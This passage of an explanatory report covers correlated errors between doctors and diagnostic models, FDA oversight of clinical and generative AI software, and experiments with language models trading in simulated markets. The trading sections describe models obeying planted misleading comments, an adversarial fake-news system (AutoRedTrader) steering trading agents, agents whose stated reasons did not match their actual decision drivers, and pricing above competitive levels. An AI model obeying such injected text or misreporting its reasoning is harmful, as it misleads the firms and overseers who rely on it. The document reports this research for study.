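The model is wrong in 75 cases. Doctors working alone are right in 60 of these, or 80%, so they could catch those errors. But if they gave up correct answers after seeing the model's advice as often as the physicians who used CORA did, they would be right in only about 39 of the 75. The model could help in the 80 cases where only the doctor is wrong.

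The suggested stopping threshold, 1.2 times the rate expected from independent errors, is about 0.86% here. The hospital must also allow for chance, so it calculates a 95% confidence interval, the range of true rates reasonably consistent with its count. For 15 shared errors in 1,000 cases, the interval runs from 0.9% to 2.5%. The whole interval is above the threshold, so the hospital should not adopt the model.

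Clearing a model is much harder, because the whole interval must lie below the threshold. With 1,000 cases and these error rates, a model passes only if it shares at most two errors with the doctor. If their errors were independent, they would share about seven, so the model would pass only 3% of the time. A count from three to fourteen is inconclusive, and the hospital must then review more cases or restrict how it uses the model.

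With 20,000 cases, independent errors would coincide about 142 times. The hospital could accept up to 145, so an independent pair's chance of passing rises to 60%. A looser threshold would require fewer cases but would pass models that share more errors with doctors.

Averages can also hide the most serious errors. It is more harmful for a doctor and a model to both miss a heart attack than a mild rash, so Amoei and colleagues recommend a stricter limit for cases where an error could cause serious harm. But if such cases make up 1% of the total, an audit of 1,000 cases would include only about ten, so the hospital would probably have to seek out more.

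They also recommend repeating the audit with doctors who can see the model's advice, because seeing it can raise the double-fault rate, as it did in Chanda and colleagues' study.

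## The FDA's line between advice to a doctor and a medical device

A hospital that audits a model as Amoei and colleagues propose does so voluntarily. In the United States, whether the model's maker must test it before doctors use it depends largely on whether the software is a medical device. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates devices, and makers of the riskier ones generally need its permission to sell them. But in the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, Congress exempted some software that advises health professionals, provided they can check the advice for themselves.

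### One diagnosis and four tests

A language model that reads a patient's notes and proposes a single diagnosis, such as gout, is exempt only if it passes four tests in the Act, which the FDA interprets in *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026).

The first test excludes software that analyses medical images, signals from diagnostic instruments, or patterns such as a heart trace. A model can pass if it reads a radiologist's written report, but not if it reads the scan itself. The distinction is less clear for hospital notes. Under the guidance, as transcribed by the consultancy Innolitics in *2026 FDA Guidance* (2026), a single blood glucose result is ordinary medical information, but software that checks hourly pulse and oxygen readings for signs of deterioration is a device because it analyses a pattern, even if it takes the readings from the patient's record.

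The software must also work from medical information, such as symptoms, test results, guidelines and published studies. The gout model seems to meet this requirement because it reads notes. But the FDA still oversees software that reaches a specific diagnosis using information nobody can trace to "well-understood and accepted sources". A language model's training text probably includes a lot of material that would not qualify, and it is unclear whether that counts against the model.

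Under the third test, the software must support a health professional's decision without replacing or directing it. The FDA accepts a list of possible diagnoses, ranked or unranked, but considers a single specific answer a directive. The gout model therefore fails this test and is legally a device. Since January 2026, though, the FDA has chosen not to enforce device requirements (a policy known as enforcement discretion) when only one option is "clinically appropriate" and the software passes the other three tests. One of the FDA's examples is close to the gout model: software that suggests diagnoses from symptoms, vital signs and laboratory results, and shows only one when the alternatives are "highly improbable".

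The last test matters most, because it is the reason for trusting the doctor as a safeguard. The software must let professionals independently review the basis for its advice, so that they do not rely primarily on it. The FDA recommends that makers describe in plain language what information the software uses, how they developed the software and how well it did in clinical studies. The output should also show the relevant facts about the patient and anything missing. The gout model's output might list a swollen toe and a high uric acid level, and include a warning that nobody has tested the joint fluid for infection.

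Software fails this test if its maker discloses too little. In one FDA example, software trained on 100,000 cases suggests a list of follow-up options after a mammogram. Although the options are not urgent, the software is still a device because its users cannot tell what it took from the patient's record, how varied its training cases were, or which facts led to the advice.

Software for urgent decisions, such as an alert for stroke or sepsis, also counts as a device, because a doctor in a hurry has little time to check its advice and automation bias gets worse. This rule is hard to apply to a model that will diagnose anything. An infected joint can look like gout and needs urgent treatment, so the gout model may be advising on an emergency even though no one intended it to. The FDA has a separate policy for products with several functions, but a model that answers one open question is hard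 to divide into functions.

The fourth test also concerns whether doctors can review the advice, and does little to establish whether their review catches mistakes. In the experiment by Chanda and colleagues, physicians who started with the right answer usually gave it up if a cited passage seemed to support the model's wrong one. The reasons a language model gives may also differ from what produced its answer, so a doctor can judge whether the reasons are good but not whether the model relied on them. The FDA notes that some makers may need to test usability. The most useful test would measure how many of the model's errors doctors catch.

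### What changed in January 2026

The FDA's previous guidance, from 2022, treated software that gave a single recommendation or a risk score for a specific disease as a device. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) reports that critics, including the current chairman of the Senate health committee, thought the FDA had added conditions with no clear basis in the Act and so held back useful software.

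Under the 2026 version, a single recommendation still fails the third test, but the FDA has relaxed its enforcement. It no longer enforces device rules on software that estimates a patient's future risk of heart disease from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test. If the software predicts the risk over the next 24 hours, the rules apply. In *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance* (2026), Faruq and Deoras of the FDA explain that urgency is no longer part of the third test, though it still counts under the fourth. The FDA also no longer requires medical information to be the sort clinicians commonly discuss, as long as accepted sources support its relevance.

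The FDA made these changes under a procedure that does not require it to seek public comment first. National Law Review's *Ringing in the New Year with Digital Health* (2026) links the changes to the administration's emphasis on deregulation and innovation.

There is a good case for the change. If only one diagnosis is plausible, a rule that favours lists encourages makers to add diagnoses that a doctor should reject. Lists may also offer little protection. In the experiment by Spitzer and colleagues, radiologists who saw a ranked list usually gave its first entry as their own answer, even when that entry was wrong.

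It is hard to decide when only one option is appropriate. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Cuts Red Tape on Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) points out that the FDA does not define "clinically appropriate". In practice, the software itself will often make that judgement, case by case. If the gout model wrongly dismisses infection as improbable, the doctor sees only one diagnosis when a second would have helped most. The model's confidence is a poor guide, since the models tested by Wind and colleagues usually repeated their dangerous wrong answers when asked again. Different models often share mistakes, so hospitals with different suppliers could all see the same wrong diagnosis, with no alternative, from products that the FDA had never reviewed.

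### The August 2026 discussion paper

The FDA has so far published only questions about how to regulate generative AI that counts as a medical device. Its discussion paper of August 18, 2026, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, covers systems that produce text, images or other content, including language models. The FDA has authorised more than 1,000 devices that use AI, but MedTech Dive reports that most do not use generative AI. UpDoc, which the FDA cleared in December 2025, does use it. Innolitics's *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) describes UpDoc as a conversational model wrapped around a fixed protocol.

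The FDA's discussion paper is neither draft nor final guidance. The FDA states that the paper proposes no policy, sets no expectations about evidence, and does not address whether current law would permit its ideas. Covington warns in *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) that formal policy could be months or years away. The FDA published its first discussion paper on AI devices in 2019 and an action plan in 2021, and the main guidance followed years later. Covington also notes that the new paper does not settle which generative AI functions are devices.

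The paper centres on a grid for judging risk. One axis is what the software does, from giving information, through directing someone to act, to acting under a clinician's supervision and then acting alone. The other is how much harm could result if someone relied on a wrong output. Suggesting hydrocortisone for poison ivy is low on the grid. Advising someone with chest pain whether to go to an emergency department is high, even though the software only gives advice. Adding "talk to your doctor" does not make such advice less directive. Software that sends everyone to hospital would also count as harmful.

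*Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026) compares this grid with the usual method for medical devices, which calculates risk by multiplying the probability of harm by its severity. In this comparison, harm becomes more probable as human supervision decreases. But supervision helps less if the doctor tends to make the same mistakes as the model. Neither axis measures how many hospitals depend on the software, so a tool used in one clinic could fall in the same square as one used in a thousand.

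### Testing before and after sale

The FDA's proposed tests resemble the way doctors qualify, with exams first and supervised practice afterwards. Makers would test the version they intend to sell on a selection from ten areas, which include recognising emergencies, admitting uncertainty, calculating doses and performing equally well for different groups of patients. Reworded questions and long conversations would show whether the product's answers are stable.

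Makers would then check the product in conditions closer to real care. They could run it on past patients' records, have actors play patients, or ask clinicians to judge its answers in real cases. They could also use shadow deployment, in which the software runs alongside normal care and records its answers without showing them to anyone treating the patient. Some products might need a full clinical study.

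Shadow deployment could give a hospital most of what it needs for the audit Amoei and colleagues propose, because the doctors decide without seeing the model's answer. None of the ten areas covers error overlap, although one includes automation bias.

Innolitics reports that the FDA is considering shared benchmarks, which would test different makers' products on the same questions. If the FDA collected the answers to each question as well as the total scores, it could see which questions every product got wrong, as Wind and colleagues did with their 34 models. That would be a direct way to find shared errors before they reached patients, but if the questions became public, makers might train their products on them.

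Graders, including language models, would have to be independent of both the device maker and the developer of the model being graded. This prevents a conflict of interest, but a grader model from an unconnected company may still mark a wrong answer as correct if it would have given the same answer, as graders did in tests by Kim and colleagues.

Once a device is on sale, its maker might repeat the tests, have independent clinicians review a sample of real outputs, and watch for declining performance. The FDA asks whether such monitoring could justify accepting more uncertainty before sale. Innolitics, which helps companies build and test these devices, strongly favours this. It argues that a study before launch tests one version of a product at one moment and can bankrupt a small company, while monitoring continues to find problems. Lenz is more doubtful that it will happen, because the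 FDA may need new legal powers to require the monitoring and, in Lenz's experience, its device centre has been reluctant to accept this kind of trade-off.

Companies have also resisted broad monitoring duties. MedTech Dive reports that in an earlier consultation, the trade group AdvaMed argued that existing quality rules were enough and that duplicate requirements could harm safety and innovation. Monitoring for decline can also miss errors that were present from the start. If a model has missed the same rare disease since it went on sale, its performance has not declined, and repeated tests would find the error only if they included that disease.

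Updates are a separate problem, because a device can change when another company alters the model inside it. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) describes a range of possible responses, from the device maker documenting a change in its own quality records to the FDA authorising it in advance. Innolitics has suggested rerunning a standard test every night to catch changes the model's supplier did not announce. If several products accept updates automatically, a bad update could reach all of them within days, but with nightly tests each maker would at least know that something had happened.

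The FDA proposes no separate scheme for agents, which are systems that plan and carry out several steps or use other software. According to Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026), an agent that coordinates appointments or writes up notes may not be a device, but one that controls another medical device may be. Agents would also be tested on whether they stay within safe limits, notice when a tool returns an error, and stop for human approval before doing something irreversible. Long chains of action matter for oversight because a mistaken first step can affect everything a doctor sees later.

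### More than 500 comments

The FDA received more than 500 comments before the comment period closed on October 19, 2026, according to RAPS's *GenAI*, an article from a society of regulatory professionals. In *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce supports the two axes but asks for objective criteria and worked examples, because two makers might place similar products differently. The Chamber also fears that the rules could change sharply between neighbouring squares, which would encourage companies to design around the boundaries instead of reducing risk.

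The Chamber opposes treating software for patients as riskier by default, and prefers tests of specific tasks to a general finding of "competency". The second point is sensible, because a model can do very well overall and still fail on one group of cases, and an average score will not show which group. Reuter (2026), in *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?*, describes the agency as still planning its policy in early November.

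### Whether the FDA could spot a shared model

Suppose ten companies sell diagnostic products built on the same language model, and each product mistakes an infected joint for gout at a different hospital. The FDA would have trouble connecting the ten cases. If the products are exempt, their makers do not have to file anything before sale or report injuries afterwards. The Cures Act requires the FDA to report every two years on the risks and benefits of exempt software, and in August the American Hospital Association (AHA, 2026) answered a request for input to that report. Hospitals can describe problems this way, but a periodic review is unlikely to catch an error while it is spreading.

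If the products are regulated devices, makers and hospitals must report certain deaths and serious injuries. The reports identify the product and its maker. This suggests, though the FDA has not said so, that the underlying model would appear only if the person reporting knew it and thought to mention it. The FDA might learn the model's name when it reviews a device, but it would still have to match ten applications with ten injury reports. In 2025 it said it would look for ways to mark devices on its public list that contain foundation models, the general-purpose models on which other products are built. Such a mark would not show which devices share a model.

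The discussion paper's most relevant idea is a voluntary, confidential file that a foundation model's developer would give the FDA, covering the model's design, training data, known failures and plans for announcing updates. Device makers could then cite the file, with permission, without seeing its contents. In *4 questions about the FDA’s approach to generative AI* (2026), Morrison Foerster partner Brigid DeCoursey Bondoc compares this to a gel capsule manufacturer telling the FDA how it makes its capsules without telling the drug companies that use them. By accepting the file, the FDA would not be approving the model for any medical purpose, and each device maker would still have to prove its own product safe.

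Hall Render expects the files to reduce duplicate paperwork and make reviews more consistent when several devices use one model. If all ten makers cited the same file, the FDA could probably also use those citations to list the products at risk, and an injury involving one would be a reason to check the other nine. This is an inference from how the files would work, and the FDA has not proposed this use.

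The list would also be incomplete. If only four of the ten makers cited the file, the other six would be missing, and exempt products would never appear. Developers have little reason to volunteer details of their failures, a problem the FDA raises in the paper. It would be simpler to require every injury report to name the underlying model and its version. This would cover every regulated device, although makers would first need to get that information from their suppliers.

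### Who answers for harm

A patient hurt by bad advice can sue the doctor for malpractice, which is mostly a matter of state law. The patient must show that the care fell below what a reasonably competent doctor would have provided in the same circumstances, and that this caused the injury. Relying on software does not excuse substandard care, so a doctor who skipped testing the joint for infection because the model suggested gout may be liable if a competent colleague would have done the test.

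Courts judge a doctor's competence largely by what other doctors do, which could cause trouble if everyone uses similar models. If most hospitals came to trust the model and tested fewer joints, the shared mistake would begin to look like ordinary care. Courts can find that a common practice is careless, but in malpractice cases they have traditionally deferred to the profession. The usual standard would therefore tend to produce a strange result, in which a doctor is less likely to be held liable for a mistake if every other doctor is making it too.

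The patient may also be able to sue the software's maker for a defective design or an inadequate warning. Courts disagree about whether software is a "product" for this purpose, and a maker of medical products can often meet its duty to warn by warning the doctor. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the Supreme Court held that the FDA's full approval of a high-risk device blocks most state-law claims about its safety. Devices that reach the market because they resemble an existing one get much less protection. Software that the FDA never reviews should get none from this rule, which leaves its maker open to lawsuits.

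Lawsuits might connect failures that the FDA's records leave separate. Lawyers who bring one claim against a maker look for other injured patients, and federal courts can combine the early stages of similar cases from across the country. But this happens only after people have been hurt, and only if they find out that a model was involved.

A 2024 civil-rights rule under the Affordable Care Act also requires health providers that receive federal money to make reasonable efforts to identify decision tools that use race, sex, age, disability or similar characteristics, and to reduce any resulting risk of discrimination. Providers had until May 2025 to start, and the duty applies whether or not the FDA treats the tool as a device. It remains in force after an October 2025 ruling by a federal court in Mississippi that set aside the same rule's protections for gender identity. The government could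 still repeal the duty, but the Act's general ban on discrimination would remain. A language model that reads patients' notes will nearly always see their age and sex, so a hospital that uses one has reason to check whether it misses more infected joints in women than in men. The rule does not help if the model misses them equally often in everyone.

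## Language models trading in simulated markets

A trade changes the price that every other trader sees, whereas a wrong diagnosis at one hospital does not change the illness of a patient at another. Traders can go wrong together by copying one another or by separately making the same mistake. *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI* (Hansen and Lee, 2025) found that language models copied other traders less than finance professionals did. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (Ross, So and colleagues, 2026) found that different models departed from the ideal trade in similar ways, and that this similarity was greater among more capable models.

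### Copying other traders

Hansen and Lee, who work in the US Federal Reserve System, repeated an experiment that Cipriani and Guarino (2009) had run with 32 people from financial institutions in London. In the experiment, eight traders trade one asset, which is equally likely to be worth 0 or 100. Each trader receives a private white or blue signal about the asset's value, which is white 70% of the time if the asset is worth 100 and blue 70% of the time if it is worth 0.

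The traders act one at a time, and each can buy one unit, sell one unit or do nothing. Everyone sees the earlier trades but not the signals behind them. Before each trade, participants state what they would do with a white signal and with a blue one, so the researchers can check whether the signal affects the decision. If a trader would make the same trade either way, that is an information cascade, and others cannot infer the trader's signal from the trade. Herding is a cascade that follows the majority of earlier trades.

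In the first version of the experiment, the price fully reflects every trade. It starts at 50, rises to 70 after one purchase and reaches about 84 after a second. A trader who then sees a blue signal should value the asset at 70, and one who sees a white signal should value it at about 93. The price lies between these values, so selling on blue and buying on white is profitable. The same is true after any series of trades, so copying other traders is never profitable.

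In the second version, the price moves slowly because a computer sets it on the assumption that most trades are random. Two purchases raise the price only to about 58. The traders know that nearly everyone has a signal, so even a trader with a blue signal should now value the asset at about 69 and buy. Following the crowd can be profitable here.

Hansen and Lee tested Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Meta's Llama 3 and Amazon's Nova Pro, with a single model playing all eight traders in each market. These are the main results, averaged across the four models:

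| Share of decisions | People, first version | Models, first version | People, second version | Models, second version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buy on white and sell on blue | 46% | 61% | 51% | 97% |
| Trade on one colour only, as the signal suggests | 20% | 29% | 20% | 3% |
| Same trade on either colour (a cascade) | 19% | 9% | 12% | 0% |
| No trade on either colour | 12% | 0% | 17% | 0% |

The models never herded. All their cascades went against the crowd because they often ignored the earlier trades. In about 63% of their written explanations, they calculated the asset's value from their own signal alone. A trader who does this values the asset at 70 with a white signal and 30 with a blue one, and so sells at a price of 84 in both cases. In one market, a run of sales had pushed the price down to 15.52, and a model with a blue signal bought because it valued the asset at 30. It ignored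 the evidence in those sales that other traders had probably seen blue signals too.

The models therefore avoided herding partly because they failed to learn from other people's trades. In the second version, copying would have been better in 37% of decisions, but the models never did it. Hansen and Lee then added a line to the prompt whenever copying was optimal. After this change, the models herded in 47% of decisions in the second version, and their average expected profit rose from 3.8 to 15 units of the experiment's currency. A trading firm would presumably tune its models for profit, so models in commercial use may copy more often. Unlike the researchers, however, a real firm would not know when copying was optimal.

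The averages also hide large differences between models. In the first version, Llama 3 fully followed its signal in 98% of decisions, while Claude 3.5 did so in only 37%, less often than the professionals did.

### When red means good news

When Hansen and Lee used green for the good signal and red for the bad one, the models' average results barely changed. The researchers then reversed the colours and said so in the instructions, which should have made no difference to a trader who followed them. Claude 3.5 got every decision wrong, selling on good news and buying on bad. Llama 3 often bought whichever colour it saw. In one explanation, it described buying on a green signal as "still a good deal", although green now meant that the asset was probably worthless.

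The models had evidently learned from human writing that green means gains. This is a Western convention; share-price screens in China show gains in red. Hansen and Lee expect the reversed colours would confuse people too, but they did not test this. Claude 3.7, the most advanced of the four models, was little affected, so the problem may fade as models improve. It could still matter when a familiar signal changes meaning, for example if a shock makes investors treat strong employment figures as bad news.

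Claude 3.5's mistakes also show that a low rate of herding does not rule out shared errors. All eight traders in its markets were wrong every time, even though none of them was copying the others.

### Splitting a trade into two parts

Ross and colleagues measured this kind of similarity between different models. They split each trade into a part that corrects the price and a remainder:

a = λG + r

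Here a is the size of the trade and G is the gap between the asset's true value and its price. λ is the amount the model typically trades for each dollar of that gap, and r is the remainder. Suppose a share is worth $120 and sells for $100, and a model typically buys 1.2 shares per dollar of gap. We would expect it to buy 24 shares. If it buys 30, the remainder is six shares, which might be a response to a recent price rise or an analyst's opinion.

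If the remainders of different traders are correlated, they never fully cancel out, no matter how many traders there are. This follows from the same variance formula that limits the value of twenty opinions.

Seven models each responded to 64 trading scenarios that varied the gap, the recent price trend, the volatility and the analysts' views. Ross and colleagues averaged five answers per scenario, estimated each model's λ and correlated the remainders for all 21 pairs of models. More capable pairs had higher correlations, whether capability was measured with MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, or with Chatbot Arena, where people vote on which of two answers is better. Sharing a provider made no significant difference. A bank that wanted its model to differ from its rivals' would therefore gain little from simply choosing a different provider.

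The remainder had a variance of 0.021 for a single model. Averaging across any number of models would remove only about half of this, leaving at least 0.010, which implies an average correlation of about 0.5 between the models' remainders.

The rise in correlations as models become more capable is less certain than the statistics suggest. The 21 pairs come from only seven models, each appearing in six pairs, so one unusual model could affect many of the results. Weaker models may also answer more erratically, which would lower their correlations even if they had the same underlying tendencies.

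The remainder is not necessarily a mistake either. Two good models might both respond sensibly to the same price trend, and the method would count this as correlation. The test is therefore better evidence that capable models trade alike than that they make the same mistakes. The earlier comparison of over 350 models on multiple-choice questions is more direct evidence of shared errors, and it also found more overlap between more accurate models.

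The paper's title makes a stronger claim, that better models can make a system riskier. The surviving variance depends on both the size of the remainders and their correlation, and a better model might have smaller remainders. Ross and colleagues calculate one minimum for all the models together, so they do not show that the minimum rises with capability.

### Sound information and misleading commentary

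Ross and colleagues also built a simulated market for a single share. Some of the traders were copies of one language model and the rest bought and sold at random. The share's true value started at 100, jumped to 120 a third of the way through the 100 rounds and fell to 90 two-thirds of the way through. The models received a noisy estimate of this value, along with the price, its recent history and their own holdings.

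When this information was sound, the average distance between price and value fell steadily as models replaced random traders. In markets made up entirely of models, it was about 1.3 with Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite, 1.7 with Claude Haiku 4.5 and 2.1 with Claude Sonnet 4.6. Models that traded more for each dollar of mispricing brought prices closer to value. Sonnet was the most capable of the three but also the most cautious.

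In the next experiment, every model trader read eight comments each round claiming that the estimate of the share's value was 25% to 30% too high and that traders should use a lower figure. If the true value is 120 and the price is 100, a trader who believes the comments will value the share at less than 100 and sell when it should buy.

Prices were less accurate in markets with more models. With only model traders, the average pricing error was five to seven times as large as in a market of random traders. In a comparison market where the comments were generic and pointed in different directions, every order the models placed moved the price towards its true value. With the misleading comments, only 68% of Gemini 2.0 Flash's orders did so, 54% of Haiku's and 42% of Sonnet's.

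The test was severe because the comments were unanimous, were repeated every round and included an instruction. The result therefore partly measures obedience. In a real market, a sceptical investor could profit by buying the underpriced shares, but the simulation had only models and random traders. Real markets also have trading halts and limits on orders, which might contain some of the damage. No human traders took part, so we can't tell whether people would have resisted the comments better.

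The simulations were also small, with one asset, three models that newer ones have since replaced, and three to five runs of each setup. Every model trader in a market was a copy of the same model. The results therefore show what happens when one widely used model receives bad information, but not whether different models at different firms would all be misled by it. The 64 scenarios compared different models, but outside a market.

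Less extreme tests suggest that misleading text often influences models. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (Ren, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on trading agents, describes AutoRedTrader, a system that wrote fake financial news and refined it according to a trading agent's reactions. The agent took 69% of the fake items into account, and 26.7% changed its trade. In another study, *Fin-Bias*, models mostly copied whatever analyst rating appeared in a report, even when the researchers had invented the rating.

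### Why less copying does not prevent shared mistakes

Hansen and Lee's results are compatible with those of Ross and colleagues because the experiments test different sources of error. In the herding experiment, each trader received a separately drawn signal. A model that relied on its own signal brought new information to the market, and one trader's misleading signal could offset another's. In the misleading-commentary experiment, all the model traders read the same text, so they could reach the same wrong conclusion even if each ignored the others.

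Suppose ten funds use the same model to read company announcements, and it mistakes an accounting change for a loss. All ten funds sell, even if none of them can see the others' orders. It would help if some of them used a different source of information or a model that does not make the same error, but preventing them from watching one another would not.

Hansen and Lee suggest that AI might make investors' reactions to news more varied, because models rely less on the crowd. This would be true if each model had information that the others lacked, but much of what trading models read, such as company accounts, news reports and central bank statements, is available to everyone. Hansen and Lee say that their study does not cover the risk of many firms using similar models.

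Their own data includes a shared mistake of this kind. In one round, when the price stood at 30, every Claude 3.5 trader declined to trade on a blue signal because each had made the same calculation and valued the asset at exactly 30. Given the earlier trades, the asset was worth about 16, so they all missed a profitable sale.

### Markets that mix different models

The obvious response to shared mistakes is to have different models in the market. Saxena, Pangallo and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Spirits*, tested 15 models and found that variety can bring its own instability. In their experiment, which other researchers had first run with people, six agents forecast an asset's price for 50 periods. The asset pays an average dividend of 3 per period and the interest rate is 5%, so it is worth 3/0.05, or 60. But its price depends on what the agents expect:

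price = (average forecast + 3) / 1.05

If all the agents forecast a price of 60, the price is 60, and if they all forecast 100, it is about 98. A shared optimistic forecast therefore nearly comes true. The agents earn money for predicting the price, not the asset's true worth.

When all six agents ran on the same model, three of the 15 models kept the price at or near 60. Five produced bubbles, in which the price stayed above 300 for at least three periods. The other seven produced none, but most of their forecasts were biased. Groups of people had formed bubbles in five of six markets.

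Saxena and colleagues then put six different models in one market. Only two of them had formed bubbles on their own, yet bubbles appeared in about half of the 50 runs, some after 25 calm periods. Only the random seed differed between runs, so a supervisor who had watched one quiet run would have learned little about the next.

GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 3 Flash, the stable models, were each placed in a market with five copies of Alibaba's Qwen3-14B, which reliably formed bubbles. Each began by forecasting the true value of 60 and then switched to following the trend. A forecast that missed the price by more than 7 earned nothing, so continuing to forecast the true value would have reduced their earnings. Gemini 3 Flash anticipated the others' likely forecasts and earned about 535 per period, compared with 320 for GPT-5 Mini. Bubbles grew and burst faster with Gemini in the market than with six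 copies of Qwen, while GPT-5 Mini had a calming effect.

Whether a model follows other traders seems to depend on its incentives as well as on the model. In the herding experiment, models gave too little attention to other traders. The agents here had no private signals, and their pay depended on matching a price that the other agents were driving, which may explain why the two results seem to conflict.

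Saxena and colleagues tried only one mixture of six models, so markets with other combinations might be calmer. Several of the advanced models could identify the original experiment when asked. Gemini 3 Flash sometimes used the price formula although nobody had given it to the agents, which may help explain its higher earnings.

### Bargaining one cent at a time

A shared habit can damage a market even when nobody has false information. *Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs* (Struski, Swistak and colleagues, 2026) repeated a 1962 experiment by the economist Vernon Smith with 11 buyers and 11 sellers. Each buyer has a private maximum price and each seller a private minimum, all between $0.75 and $3.25. The traders post offers until a buyer and a seller agree. Economic theory predicts six trades at about $2.

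Smith's human traders came close to this within five rounds. By then their prices typically differed from $2 by 3.5% (measured as a standard deviation). The figure was 11.7% for GPT-5.4 mini, 15.6% for GPT-5.4 and 28.1% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. In the last round, the three models' markets achieved 91%, 67% and 72% of the possible gains from trade, respectively.

When the models improved on the previous offer, they usually did so by only a cent. GPT-5.4 usually refused to close a deal until the gap between the best offers had almost disappeared, and many rounds ended before that happened. This tactic is reasonable for one bargainer, but when everyone uses it, profitable deals do not take place.

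A longer time limit might have allowed more trades, and the human results come from a single session. The smallest model did best, but Struski and colleagues did not design the experiment to test the effect of size. They also warn against treating high prices as proof that models are colluding. Ren and colleagues describe a study in which GPT-4 agents setting prices for competing firms quickly reached prices above the competitive level without being told to cooperate. But if model traders fail to reach the competitive price even without colluding, a high price alone does not show whether they colluded.

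### Thirty copies that disagreed

Copies of the same model do not always make the same decision. In *Ex Machina*, Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues (2026) had copies of DeepSeek's R1 decide whether to withdraw money from an investment fund. The fund has 50 investors, and 30 of them can withdraw early. Anyone who withdraws receives 1. The return for staying depends on how strong the fund's investments are and how many others withdraw, because the fund must sell assets at a loss to pay for withdrawals.

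At one level of fund strength, an investor who stays receives 1.10 if nobody leaves, but only about 0.72 if the other 29 leave. An investor does best to stay if everyone else stays and to leave if everyone else leaves. All the copies withdrew when the fund was very weak, and all stayed when it was strong. In between, only some withdrew.

The copies had received identical instructions, with the randomness setting at zero, but their written reasoning contained different predictions about the other investors. Some copies predicted that everyone would choose the outcome best for the group, while others predicted that everyone would play safe or assumed that each investor was equally likely to stay or leave. Tiny numerical differences in running the model apparently produced these different lines of reasoning.

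In another study that Ren and colleagues describe, leading models given identical inputs repeated the same decision between 50% and 96% of the time. Two firms with the same model and the same data could still sometimes trade differently.

But the copies in the fund experiment disagreed only when they had no firm basis for predicting what the others would do. When Anand and colleagues gave each copy a private and slightly inaccurate estimate of the fund's strength, the copies settled on a common belief about one another and withdrew or stayed roughly as economic theory predicts. A supervisor could not rely on copies disagreeing during a crisis, when one alarming piece of news might give them all the same expectation.

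Anand and colleagues also tested simpler algorithms that learn by trial and error, a type already common in trading. These algorithms coordinated much more closely than the language models. When the fund could default, they withdrew far more often than the theory predicts, because they had learned from losses early in training to avoid staying in the fund. Replacing such algorithms with language models could therefore make some runs on funds less likely, but it would also make those runs harder to predict.

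### What is known about live trading

Language models already trade with real money, but the public evidence mostly concerns whether they make a profit. In October 2025, Nof1 started Alpha Arena, a contest that gave six leading models $10,000 each to trade cryptocurrency derivatives. According to Ren and colleagues, most of them lost money over the short season, and their stated confidence in a trade did not correspond to how well they did. In DeepFund, a test on current market data, only one of nine models made money over 24 trading days in which the S&P 500 share index fell 6.9%.

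Tests on past data make the models look better than they are, because their training data may already include what happened next. In the study *Profit Mirage*, trading agents' risk-adjusted returns fell by 51% to 62% once the test moved beyond the period their training covered.

Models may have a wider effect through advice. Saxena and colleagues cite a 2025 report by Lloyds Banking Group in which 56% of UK adults had used AI in the previous year to help manage their money. Of these users, 37% used it for investment research and recommendations. They presumably place most of their own orders, so trading records would not show that a model had influenced them.

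Some indirect evidence suggests that models push investors in the same direction. Ren and colleagues describe research in which most models preferred technology stocks and large companies. They also report that a model's reading of news headlines could predict the next day's share returns, but that the predictions became less useful as language models spread. We would expect this decline if many traders were acting on the same interpretation, but markets can also become quicker to absorb news for other reasons. Another study, however, found that models trading on live data had distinct and stable styles.

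In November 2026 Ren and colleagues reported that none of the studies they had reviewed recorded coordination between trading agents at different firms in a live market or applied a standard measure of herding to live trades by such agents. One such measure checks whether traders in a share buy together or sell together more often than chance would predict. It would detect both shared mistakes and copying, but could not tell them apart.

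Researchers could start with public contests, where a blockchain records some of the trades, though a handful of contest accounts can't represent banks and investment funds. To find out why several firms sold at once, an investigator would need to know which model version each firm used and what the model had read before the trade. Asking the models would not be enough, because Ren and colleagues found repeated cases in which an agent's stated reasons did not match what had driven its decision.

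## Knight Capital and the limits placed on trading algorithms

Regulators wrote rules for automated trading long before language models could place orders. Most of these rules require each firm to check its own orders before they reach the market and to stop them quickly if something goes wrong. The best-known failure of such checks occurred on August 1, 2012, when Knight Capital, an American broker, lost more than $460 million in about 45 minutes.

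### One server out of eight

At the time, Knight accounted for about 10% of trading in US-listed shares. *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order by the US Securities and Exchange Commission, traces the failure to an update of Knight's order router, the program that split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. The update was meant to let customers join a New York Stock Exchange programme for retail investors that opened that morning.

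The new code reused a yes-or-no flag that had once switched on a function called Power Peg. Knight had stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left the function on its servers. In 2005 Knight moved the counter that Power Peg used to tell when an order was complete, and never tested whether the function still worked. In late July 2012, a technician installed the new code on seven servers and missed the eighth. Nobody checked the work, and Knight had no written procedure requiring a check.

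On August 1, the seven updated servers worked correctly. On the eighth server, the flag switched on Power Peg, which kept sending orders after the customers' orders had been filled. From 212 customer orders, the router made over 4 million trades in 154 stocks. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it had not meant to buy, and had sold about $3.15 billion of shares it did not own. In 37 of those stocks, the price moved by more than 10% while Knight accounted for over half the trading.

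Staff had several chances to prevent this or stop it sooner. Before the market opened, Knight's systems sent them 97 e-mails that mentioned a Power Peg error, but Knight had not designed these messages as alerts and nobody acted on them. The unwanted shares went into an account with a $2 million limit, but exceeding the limit did not block further orders. Senior staff could see the positions growing on a monitoring screen, but it did not show the limits. The engineers then removed the new code from the seven servers that were working correctly, which made Power Peg run on those as well.

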